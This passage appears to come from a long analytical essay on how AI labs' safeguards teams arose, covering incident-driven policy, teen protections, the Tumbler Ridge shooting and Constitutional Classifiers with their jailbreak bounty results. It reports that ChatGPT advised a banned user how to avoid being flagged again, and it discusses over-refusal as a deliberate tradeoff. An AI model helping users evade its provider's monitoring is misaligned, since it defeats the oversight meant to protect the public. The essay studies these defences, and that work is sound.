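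Investigators also see the activity of innocent people. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. When it investigated distillation, it found that Chinese companies had passed Claude the conversations of their own customers, who had never agreed to deal with Anthropic. The conversations included names, email addresses and working passwords.

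The labs have responded partly with technical limits such as Clio's anonymous groups, although staff can still go from a group to particular accounts. Anthropic also withheld the names and institutions of the scientists in its biology cases, and said it was not claiming they meant harm.

Anthropic mainly argues that some abuse can't be found any other way. A request about how a virus evades the immune system looks the same from a vaccine researcher and a weapons programme, so a classifier can't reliably separate them. In two of the five biology cases, the classifier let the work proceed by design, because it was built to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires some data retention and evidence of who the user is and where they work. It adds that AI companies will see threats that governments can't, and that early warning could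 help prevent them.

The argument is persuasive for biology, where one missed case could be catastrophic. It is much weaker for the Kenyan operator whose batches of 50 political tweets reached no real audience, by Anthropic's rating. Anthropic also describes the secrets that researchers reveal by accident as valuable for defence, which goes beyond catching rule-breakers and comes close to gathering intelligence. Investigators had closely read the work of the two scientists studying venoms and toxins, but the stated reason for banning their accounts was that they used Claude from a region Anthropic doesn't serve.

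## How incidents, launches and law set the agenda

A safeguards team detects far more than it can investigate, so it must choose what to work on next. Outside events, such as a newspaper story, a product launch or a new law, often determine its choice. Social media platforms had worked like this for years, and people who moved from them to AI labs would have been used to it.

### From an incident to a metric

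Suppose a journalist finds teenagers using a photo-sharing app to sell refills for electronic cigarettes. An employee who sees the story escalates it to managers who can act quickly, and moderators delete the accounts in the story that afternoon. Policy staff then notice that the rules ban tobacco sales but don't mention refills, and add a sentence. Engineers use the deleted posts to train a classifier, and data scientists start to estimate the prevalence of refill sales. The vice president in charge sees that estimate every month, long after the journalist has moved on.

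This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, but each step depends on the one before. If nobody reports a harm, policy staff have no reason to write a rule about it, and engineers have no labelled examples for a classifier. The company also has no figures on the harm, so a manager who wanted to put more people on it would have little evidence for doing so.

Anthropic describes its safeguards as layers rather than a cycle, but several documented cases at both labs follow the same sequence of steps.

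### What people did with GPT-3

OpenAI based its first defences on forecasts because it had hardly any customers and so hardly any incidents. As it explained in March 2022, it designed its early rules and detection tools around dangers predicted by its own and outside research, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its model for writing code. It then caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it hadn't foreseen or had expected to be rare. Some produced spam for dubious medical products, and others used the model to act out racist fantasies. OpenAI changed its detection work in response.

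OpenAI initially capped the length of GPT-3's output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that the cap had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short comments, which can make a misleading post look popular, might be the greater danger. Its later cases involved both short comments and long articles. The accounts that attacked the dissident Cai Xia in short comments also placed long articles on Latin American news sites.

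OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse when it had no clear policy on them, as one would expect from the cycle.

Anyone from a platform integrity team would have expected plenty of spam for miracle cures, a very ordinary kind of internet abuse. OpenAI had banned spam in 2020, so it knew of the danger but misjudged how common it would be. Platform staff knew from years of experience which abuses turn up daily and which hardly ever do. That differs from the knowledge in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which carefully considered what could happen.

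### Elections and launches

Companies know the dates of elections and of their own product releases in advance, so they can take some of the steps before anything goes wrong. Anthropic prepared its banner for the 2024 American election in this way, and the company doesn't mention any voter complaint that prompted it.

The launch of Claude's computer use feature prompted Anthropic to build defences against spam, after its own tests pointed to the danger. The company also added protections against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that a model reading it will obey them. The user is the victim of such an attack, and the attacker may have no account for the lab to ban.

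A program that can click through websites could do many kinds of harm, and Anthropic's example is spam, which email and social media companies had fought for decades. The example is only weak evidence that Anthropic's concerns came from trust and safety work at those companies, though they could have. A tool that fills in forms by itself is so well suited to spam that a tester with no platform experience would probably have thought of it too.

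Planning around launches tends to favour new features over old ones. If people slowly learn to abuse a feature that a lab released two years ago, no launch date forces the lab to test it again.

### Teenagers and emotional reliance

Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company, sometimes in place of other people. It is hard to analyse in terms of actors, behaviours and content, as Stamos teaches, because there may be no bad actor. OpenAI had a self-harm classifier by 2022, but such classifiers score individual pieces of text. A lonely teenager could talk to ChatGPT every night for months without writing a message that breaks a rule, and the danger might come from the chatbot's replies.

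The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI has denied their claims. That November, Vykhrest described other lawsuits by parents whose children had died after talking to AI companions, as well as congressional hearings on a leaked Meta policy that had let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. She thought this resembled the public outcry against social media platforms in 2018.

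OpenAI changed its policies repeatedly over the next year. In August 2025, amid press coverage of violent incidents linked to ChatGPT, it published an account of how the chatbot handled users in distress. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had admitted the model's safety performance could degrade during long conversations. This weakness is important because the people most attached to a chatbot presumably have the longest conversations with it.

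That autumn OpenAI introduced parental controls. Parents can't read a teenager's conversations by default, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and reviewers find signs of serious self-harm. It also promised to estimate users' ages and stop ChatGPT from flirting with minors, commitments that Tech Policy Press welcomed. In December it added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) attributed the change to growing pressure over young people's use of chatbots. Under these principles, ChatGPT should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, romantic role play and keeping secrets about dangerous behaviour, according to Mashable's *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*.

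ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, combined these measures. It suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and families can set "Quiet Hours" when it is unavailable, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Unlike a self-harm classifier, these features directly address reliance.

OpenAI also published a measure of reliance in October 2026, reporting that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. An average is a poor measure of the few who might be in trouble. If 99 teenagers use a chatbot for ten minutes a day and one uses it for eight hours, the average is still under 15 minutes. In the same month the non-profit Common Sense Media found that the teen version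 of ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

Anthropic has given part of this work to its enforcement staff. In an undated job advertisement, *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, User Well-Being*, the company seeks a manager for cases involving child safety, mental health, exploitation and age checks. It asks for experience in trust and safety, content moderation or policy enforcement, and prefers applicants who know tools such as PhotoDNA. That background suits work on child abuse images, but it is less clearly suited to cases in which the user is the person at risk, because closing a suicidal teenager's account might only remove a source of help.

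The order of events suggests that lawsuits and press coverage at least sped up OpenAI's changes, though the company may have begun some of the work earlier. It had plenty of warning, since platforms had faced worries about children's safety for years and ChatGPT had been public for almost three years when OpenAI introduced the parental controls.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and a younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Ten days later OpenAI confirmed that it had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. The Wall Street Journal had reported this first, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

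O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, that an automated system had flagged the account and a person had reviewed it. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its usage policy and considered referring it to the police, but decided that the conversations didn't meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company told reporters that it tries not to refer people too readily, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026).

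The people suing OpenAI give a different account, in which two employees who reviewed the conversations saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

Closing an account may be enough to deal with a spammer, whose offence consists of using the service. But someone who may be planning a murder can carry on without ChatGPT, and after a ban the company can no longer see what they write. This user got around her ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The magazine Mother Jones later reported that, on that account, ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid being flagged again.

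After the story came out, Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary wrote a letter promising direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban and regular checks on the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. The next week Solomon asked the company to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter quoted in NDTV's *Sam Altman Apologises For OpenAI's Failure To Alert Cops About Canada Shooting*.

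OpenAI also changed its rules so that reviewers can refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today. She dated the work on these criteria to "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If OpenAI made the changes before February, the shooting can't have been the cause, although earlier violence might have been. When OpenAI described its methods in August 2025, the incidents in the news included a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

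OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (late April 2026) described the whole process, from automated detection to human review, bans, appeals and referral. It also described work on warning signs that emerge only across a long conversation or several conversations. This work produced safety summaries, which give ChatGPT context about such signs. OpenAI built them for self-harm and harm to others, the harms in the headlines, but said it might try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where harms are rarer.

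In October 2026, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the figure had no baseline. Without earlier figures or the number of accounts reviewed, outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria changed anything. The figure also doesn't show how often the police found a real threat. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that OpenAI would publish a Community Safety Report on violence prevention in early 2027.

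OpenAI announced new limits on ChatGPT along with the number. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and it can end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even when the question seems harmless. OpenAI is accepting more over-refusal for the sake of safety, so a teenager writing a crime story may get a less useful answer.

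It is unclear whether a referral would have saved anyone. Police already knew of the attacker's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, which she or her family later got back, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called OpenAI's decision "a missed opportunity". Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, warned against making AI companies a private surveillance arm of the police. Vaillancourt's view is easier to support now that everyone knows which account mattered. The reviewers didn't know that in June 2025, and a threshold low enough to catch the account would probably have sent police to many people who were no danger.

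### Lawsuits and online safety laws

Families, survivors, the province and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, and a federal court in California is handling them together. In November 2026 OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss them. According to Infobae, they argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that they had no duty to warn the police, because neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. They also argued that ChatGPT is a service that keeps changing rather than a product that can be defective, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

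If the court rejects the argument about a duty to warn, labs will have a financial reason to refer more people, whatever their safeguards staff think best. Publicity adds to the pressure. A judge ordered OpenAI to unseal the attacker's chat logs on 8 December, with some redactions, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. In October, eight American states had sued OpenAI over harm to users, particularly teenagers, according to the French-language article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works.

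Online safety laws create similar pressure even without a particular disaster. Anthropic has advertised for a "Content Moderation Specialist" in its compliance department, separate from the safeguards team, to run its programme for the European Union's Digital Services Act, the Online Safety Acts of the United Kingdom and Australia, and similar laws elsewhere. The job is mainly to assess risks for regulators.

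OpenAI already publishes annual figures under the European law, according to its *Transparency Report 2025*. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 reports of child exploitation to NCMEC, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is about 700 a day, compared with roughly two police referrals a day for violence. Child abuse images have had a legal definition, shared hash lists and a place to send reports for many years, so a lab can process them in bulk, but someone has to weigh each threat of violence individually.

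A lab could therefore work on child safety, self-harm and violent threats because the law requires it, without having hired anyone from a platform. Australia passed its act in 2021, the EU in 2022 and the United Kingdom in 2023, so these laws can't explain the list of banned uses that OpenAI published in 2020, though they could explain much of the growth in this work since then.

But the platforms' history helped shape the laws. Vykhrest argues that the scandals of the 2010s led to hurried rules such as NetzDG, a German law on illegal online speech that she considers too blunt. Legislators who wrote the later acts also had social media in mind. So even a lab staffed entirely by machine-learning graduates would take on some of the platforms' concerns through these laws.

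Jackson gives less credit to law itself and thinks social pressure and the threat of regulation led to many of the profession's most important achievements. OpenAI's teen protections fit this view fairly well, since most appeared while parents were suing and before any court had ordered a change.

### A common harm and a rare one

An agenda built on incidents favours harms that happen often. An invented example shows by how much. Risk A causes 1,000 harms of size 1 every year. Risk B has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a single harm of size 1,000,000, and otherwise causes nothing. The expected loss is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size:

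A: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 a year

B: 0.005 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 a year

On average, B causes five times as much harm as A. But B has only a 0.5% chance of happening each year, so the chance that it doesn't happen in ten years is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%. After a decade, a team that learned only from incidents would probably have recorded 10,000 harms from A and none from B, and it would have rules, classifiers and a monthly chart only for A.

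The objection to this example is that A's 1,000 is a count and B's 0.5% is a guess. The comparison depends on the guess:

| B's yearly chance | B's expected yearly loss | Compared with A | Chance of no B event in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | Half | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Equal | 99.0% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 5 times | 95.1% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 50 times | 59.9% |

Ten years without a B event provide almost no evidence about whether its yearly chance is 0.5% or 0.05%. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should still put about 49% on the higher one. At the usual 95% confidence level, the decade rules out only yearly chances above about 26%. The record therefore can't establish whether B is more or less important than A.

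When a company acts on guesses, anyone who can imagine a bigger disaster can claim a bigger share of the budget, and no later count will prove them wrong. How much harm a team can prevent also matters. If a year's work would cut A by a tenth, saving 100 a year, but would only lower B's chance from 0.5% to 0.495%, saving 50 on average, the team should work on A even though B's expected loss is larger.

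Anthropic's safeguards team uses what it calls a Unified Harm Framework when it writes policies. Staff consider how likely a misuse is and how much physical, psychological, economic or societal harm it could do, or how much it could harm individual autonomy. This directs attention to harms that haven't happened yet. But Anthropic says the framework isn't a formal grading system, so it can't settle a choice between two harms, and staff still have to decide how much weight to give a guess about the future.

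### Learning from deployment

OpenAI argues for releasing models gradually because people learn things from using them that they wouldn't learn from research. Its 2022 method was to analyse the risks before release, start with a small group of users, test new uses with a few customers, watch for misuse and review what had gone wrong. The length cap on GPT-3 is good evidence for this approach, because forecasting had produced the wrong rule and a trial corrected it. OpenAI also found that academic tests often didn't reflect the misuse it saw in practice. Its commercial interest in releasing models doesn't make these findings wrong. It also accepted that some models would benefit more than others from study before release.

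Vykhrest, now a fellow at the French Center for AI Safety, thinks labs are relearning lessons that platforms have already learned. She wants companies to ask at the design stage what could go wrong and who would be hurt. She argues that adding safety later costs far more and works less well, but gives no figures. The teen protections support her view, since trouble with children was predictable from the platforms' history. OpenAI's surprise at the amount of spam also supports it. Tumbler Ridge supports it less clearly, because deciding when to report a private conversation to the police is hard even with experience, and the platforms had no settled answer for OpenAI to copy.

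Like OpenAI, Vykhrest says that every technology used by enough people will cause unexpected harm, so companies need to detect it quickly and respond. She and OpenAI disagree mostly about how much a company could have known beforehand. Both assume that the company will still be able to apply the lesson after the harm occurs.

People who worry about catastrophes reject that assumption. If someone released an engineered virus that spread around the world, a better classifier the following month would be of little use. Releasing a model gradually might give no warning, because a small trial mostly shows what typical users do. If one user in 50 million were willing and able to cause such a disaster, a trial with 10,000 users would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including such a person.

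The argument is weaker for dangers that build up in stages. Hackers usually try smaller attacks before larger ones, and GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic broke up in 2025, showed defenders early on what AI agents could do. Labs can also learn before an attack by testing whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous task. Anthropic does this with government and industry partners for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and labs have adopted some of their protections against such weapons before any known attack.

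## Catastrophic misuse and the work that came from outside trust and safety

Catastrophic misuse is misuse that could cause mass casualties or comparable damage, chiefly with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It is the part of a safeguards team's work that the history of trust and safety explains least. Labs built their protections against biological weapons without an attack to respond to. The incident cycle starts with a report of harm, so it could not have produced them. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described a preventive approach because the company thought it unacceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before choosing its safeguards.

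### From a dangerous ability to a protection

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab has said it will add stronger protections. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework the same year. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons when it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use them. A model reaches OpenAI's similar "High" level in biology when it could give novices with some relevant training meaningful help in creating a biological or chemical threat. The Preparedness Framework is meant for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

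No lab can directly test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because that would mean asking volunteers to build one. Instead, specialists describe the stages an attacker has to get through and where people usually fail, and the lab designs harmless or partial tests that stand in for those stages. Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts at the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit SecureBio, among others, who convinced the company that most of the danger lay in long processes that would require repeated help. Its protections are therefore meant to stop someone from extracting a long series of detailed answers, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

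OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it is confident it has sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and advises the leadership, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company may delay the release, limit who can use the model or switch off some features. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI also requires stronger safeguards while the model is in development.

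Anthropic's rule requires the stronger protections if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company hasn't yet established that the model is far enough below it. An inconclusive test result can therefore be enough to require them.

### Claude Opus 4, from test result to filter

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic launched under its AI Safety Level 3 protections. The company had started preparing before it tested the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was safely below the threshold for these protections but had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections whether or not it needed them.

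One of the main tests was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with a tool than without it. Anthropic described the trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a published account of the model's abilities and risks. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use basic internet resources, and another group also had a version of the model without its safeguards. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

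The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the stronger protections. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70 and launched without them.

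Anthropic was right not to rely on the small margin. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, a difference that could easily come from one or two people in a group that small, the uplift would have been about 2.9. The upper line, a fivefold uplift, was also of little use in this trial. If Anthropic calculated uplift as the ratio of average scores, no model could have reached that line, because even a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's. The trial could therefore provide evidence that a model was probably safe but hardly any that it was dangerous.

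Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks for AI agents, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as reassuring and scores above 80% as evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, in its best of five attempts, and 72% on the second. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on only 17, one fewer than its predecessor and short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic. A multiple-choice virology test was no longer useful, because even Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored higher than the human experts. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but it also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

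American and British government institutes also tested the model before its release. For nuclear and radiological weapons, Anthropic relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only general results because the details are sensitive.

Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for Level 3 protections. The most visible protection was a set of classifiers that checked prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also ran more powerful classifiers after conversations ended, to find misuse attempts that the real-time ones had missed. It offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around the classifiers, and hired threat intelligence firms to watch public forums and black markets for such methods. It planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks when someone found a weakness.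 Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. Other measures protected the model itself from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that stored the model.

Anthropic had already decided to prepare these protections, so the test result was only part of the reason for them. But after the result, Anthropic could no longer launch the model without them. The company also said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold, which a platform would be unlikely to say about its rules on child abuse images.

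### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The filters came from research that Anthropic had published in January 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content a model may and may not produce. For chemical weapons, the permitted list included explanations of common medicines and secondary-school chemistry, and the forbidden list included ways to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The permitted list is meant to prevent over-refusal, since a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might start to block all chemistry.

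A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote questions and answers for the categories on the list. The researchers varied these examples by translating and rewording them, and had a model imitate known attacks. They also added harmless material collected from contractors. Platforms had trained their classifiers on moderators' verdicts, but weapons requests are too rare to provide many verdicts, so Anthropic made its own examples. If the rules change, the company can generate new examples without having people relabel everything.

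Sharma and colleagues then trained two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the answer stops if the estimate passes a set limit. This partly solves the problem of users copying an answer before a slower check has finished.

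One high estimate is enough to end an answer, so the training has to reflect that. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the classifier's scores after each token, training uses a mixture of the latest score and the highest so far:

p = (1 − ω) × (latest score) + ω × (highest score so far)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. Early on, the classifier learns from every token, which keeps training stable. Later it learns mainly from the highest score, since that score determines whether the answer is stopped.

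### Attacks stopped, extra refusals and computing cost

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field, because a novice would need reliable help with every stage of a long process.

They invited 405 people to test an early version through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), and about 183 were active. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about dangerous weapons. An automated grader compared their answers with those of an unprotected model. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers with even half the unprotected model's detail. The most successful participant got six answers with detail similar to the unprotected model's, counting all their reports.

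This version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for practical use. The researchers then trained a more practical version, with rules only about chemical weapons. In automated tests, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing required rose by 23.7%. The test attacks were chosen to be difficult to block, so these success rates don't show how often a typical user could get past either system.

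The 0.38-point increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, or only 19 extra refusals. It was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, and genuine weapons requests are so rare that nearly everyone affected would be innocent. With the broader rules from the human test, the improved method refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The bounty hunters never attacked the improved version, so the results don't show that one system was both practical and able to withstand thousands of hours of human attacks.

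Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. They assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate their most successful tester achieved. The chance of detailed answers to all N steps is then 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They called the model illustrative, partly because it treats the steps as independent. An attacker who gets good answers to most steps may be able to find the rest elsewhere, which would make the filters less protective than the formula suggests.

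A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to make the system both stronger and cheaper. Their first change was to judge each answer together with the question that produced it. Their second was to check everything with a cheap classifier and send only suspicious conversations to an expensive one, as OpenAI does for biology. In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude already computes while writing. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores:

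final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares four versions. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
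| One filter for question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then combined score | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is that the new system needs less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues emphasised that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. In their own measurements, though, the older type of system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two of the newer systems refused less often than the final version.

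The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between one and two serious weaknesses on average, and would have found one or none almost half the time by chance. Even at the first system's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. However, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak.

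Bounty hunters had also failed to find a jailbreak that made the third system answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore fairly weak evidence of safety. In July 2026, Anthropic said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak against its newest system. The British and American government institutes tested various versions of the classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, don't say which.

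### What platforms supplied and what they did not

Much of this would be familiar to a content moderator. The constitution serves the same purpose as a platform's written rules and, like them, includes examples of acceptable and unacceptable content. Filters check material before or while a user sees it. At OpenAI, when a monitor blocks an answer about biology, automated systems review the case and people step in if necessary. The company can then suspend the account, investigate the user and, in extreme cases, tell the police. Social networks took similar steps, in much the same order, to deal with fraud and child exploitation.

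The origin of bug bounties is harder to trace. Large technology companies used them, but Anthropic describes its programme as following best practice for securing valuable software. The programme probably came from computer security, a field that Brundage and colleagues recommended as a model for AI researchers in 2018.

Platforms couldn't supply expertise in weapons. OpenAI employed people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology to write and check its test material. It found that most people skilled at breaking AI models couldn't judge whether an answer about biology was dangerous, and most biologists couldn't break the models, so it paired them for its most sophisticated tests. An uplift trial tries to measure how much better someone would build a bomb after reading instructions, which a platform doesn't need to know to remove them.

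Government involvement also took a new form. Police forces and election officials had long reported harmful content to platforms, but with AI, officials test a product before its public release, sometimes using knowledge that the company isn't allowed to see.

Verified access, which gives vetted professionals abilities the public doesn't get, also has a different origin. Social networks mostly apply one set of rules to everyone, with exceptions for material such as news photographs. Anthropic instead checks that an organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy, and can then exempt it from some classifiers. This resembles how OpenAI approved GPT-3 customers in 2020, before it had a head of trust and safety.

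The practices that labs took from social media platforms therefore explain much of what happens after a system flags a dangerous conversation, but they explain much less about why the lab was looking for that conversation or how it decided which details were too dangerous to give.

### Who does the work

AI researchers appear to have led the development of Anthropic's filters, judging by the published author lists. The 2025 paper came from the Safeguards Research Team, which Anthropic set up to work on monitoring and related methods for both misuse and misalignment. Most of the credits are for generating data, training classifiers and building tests. Three people, Anjali Gopal, Logan Graham and Francesco Mosconi, provided expertise on the harms. Jan Leike, the alignment researcher who co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 post on misuse, helped supervise the work and gave general guidance on the 2026 paper.

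Vinay Rao, Colleen Mearn and Jacob Klein, the Anthropic leaders publicly known to have worked at platforms, aren't listed as authors on either paper. But policy writers and the analysts who review flagged accounts often don't appear on research papers, and author lists don't give people's previous jobs. Anthropic's wider Safeguards organisation also builds the infrastructure that runs such filters, and its advertisement for an infrastructure engineer named experience of moderation or fraud detection as an advantage. People from platforms may therefore contribute more to running the filters than they did to inventing them.

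### Did the tools come first?

A weaker form of the lineage claim could still hold. Perhaps safeguards teams took on catastrophic misuse because it looked enough like ordinary abuse for their tools to fit, with a person who has bad intentions, a request that breaks a rule and an account to close. On this reading, the concern came from outside trust and safety, but the profession's habits made it seem like a problem safeguards teams could handle.

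The order of events counts against part of this. Anthropic committed to weapons thresholds in 2023, more than a year before it published Constitutional Classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues described their research as part of meeting those commitments. Anthropic built the filters to address a risk it had already identified. By 2025 the same policy also had thresholds for AI systems that can automate AI research, a danger that doesn't involve an abusive customer or forbidden text. Anthropic evidently didn't choose which dangers to cover based on what a content filter could stop.

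Cyberattacks provide a second test of whether catastrophic misuse entered the agenda through existing trust and safety tools. Anthropic banned hundreds of accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, much as a platform would ban fraudsters, but its Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for cyber abilities when Claude Opus 4 came out. The policy did have a threshold for biological weapons, although there was no publicly known attack. If catastrophic misuse had entered the agenda through the existing tools, cyber misuse, which enforcement staff already dealt with, should have been at least as likely to get a threshold.

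The weaker claim better explains how the labs divided the work. Once Anthropic had decided that biological weapons mattered, it could use written rules, classifiers and account closures against them, so a safeguards team was an obvious choice to do the work. The first filters covered only biological weapons, where experts could write down much of what a model shouldn't explain. In cybersecurity, a defender and an attacker may ask exactly the same question, so labs have had to rely more on checking who the user is. How well the tools suited each danger thus seems to have affected the kind of protection and perhaps who was responsible for it, though no published account describes how a lab made that choice.

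### Thresholds and access in late 2026

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy's thresholds now cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The company assesses cyberattacks under a separate framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with laws including California's SB 53. Legal pressure has therefore begun to affect work on catastrophic misuse too.

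OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out multi-step tasks. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that the company thought the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had already built early versions of its biology safeguards into models below that level. A month before the release, OpenAI described the necessary standard as "near perfection", with human monitors to catch what automated detection missed, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

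| Model | The company's judgment | Main protections or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic could not rule out that it needed Level 3 protections against weapons misuse | Filters for biological weapons, with exemptions for vetted organisations |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry | Stronger biology safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI judged that it met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity | Stronger protections, with limits on its most powerful cyber tools |

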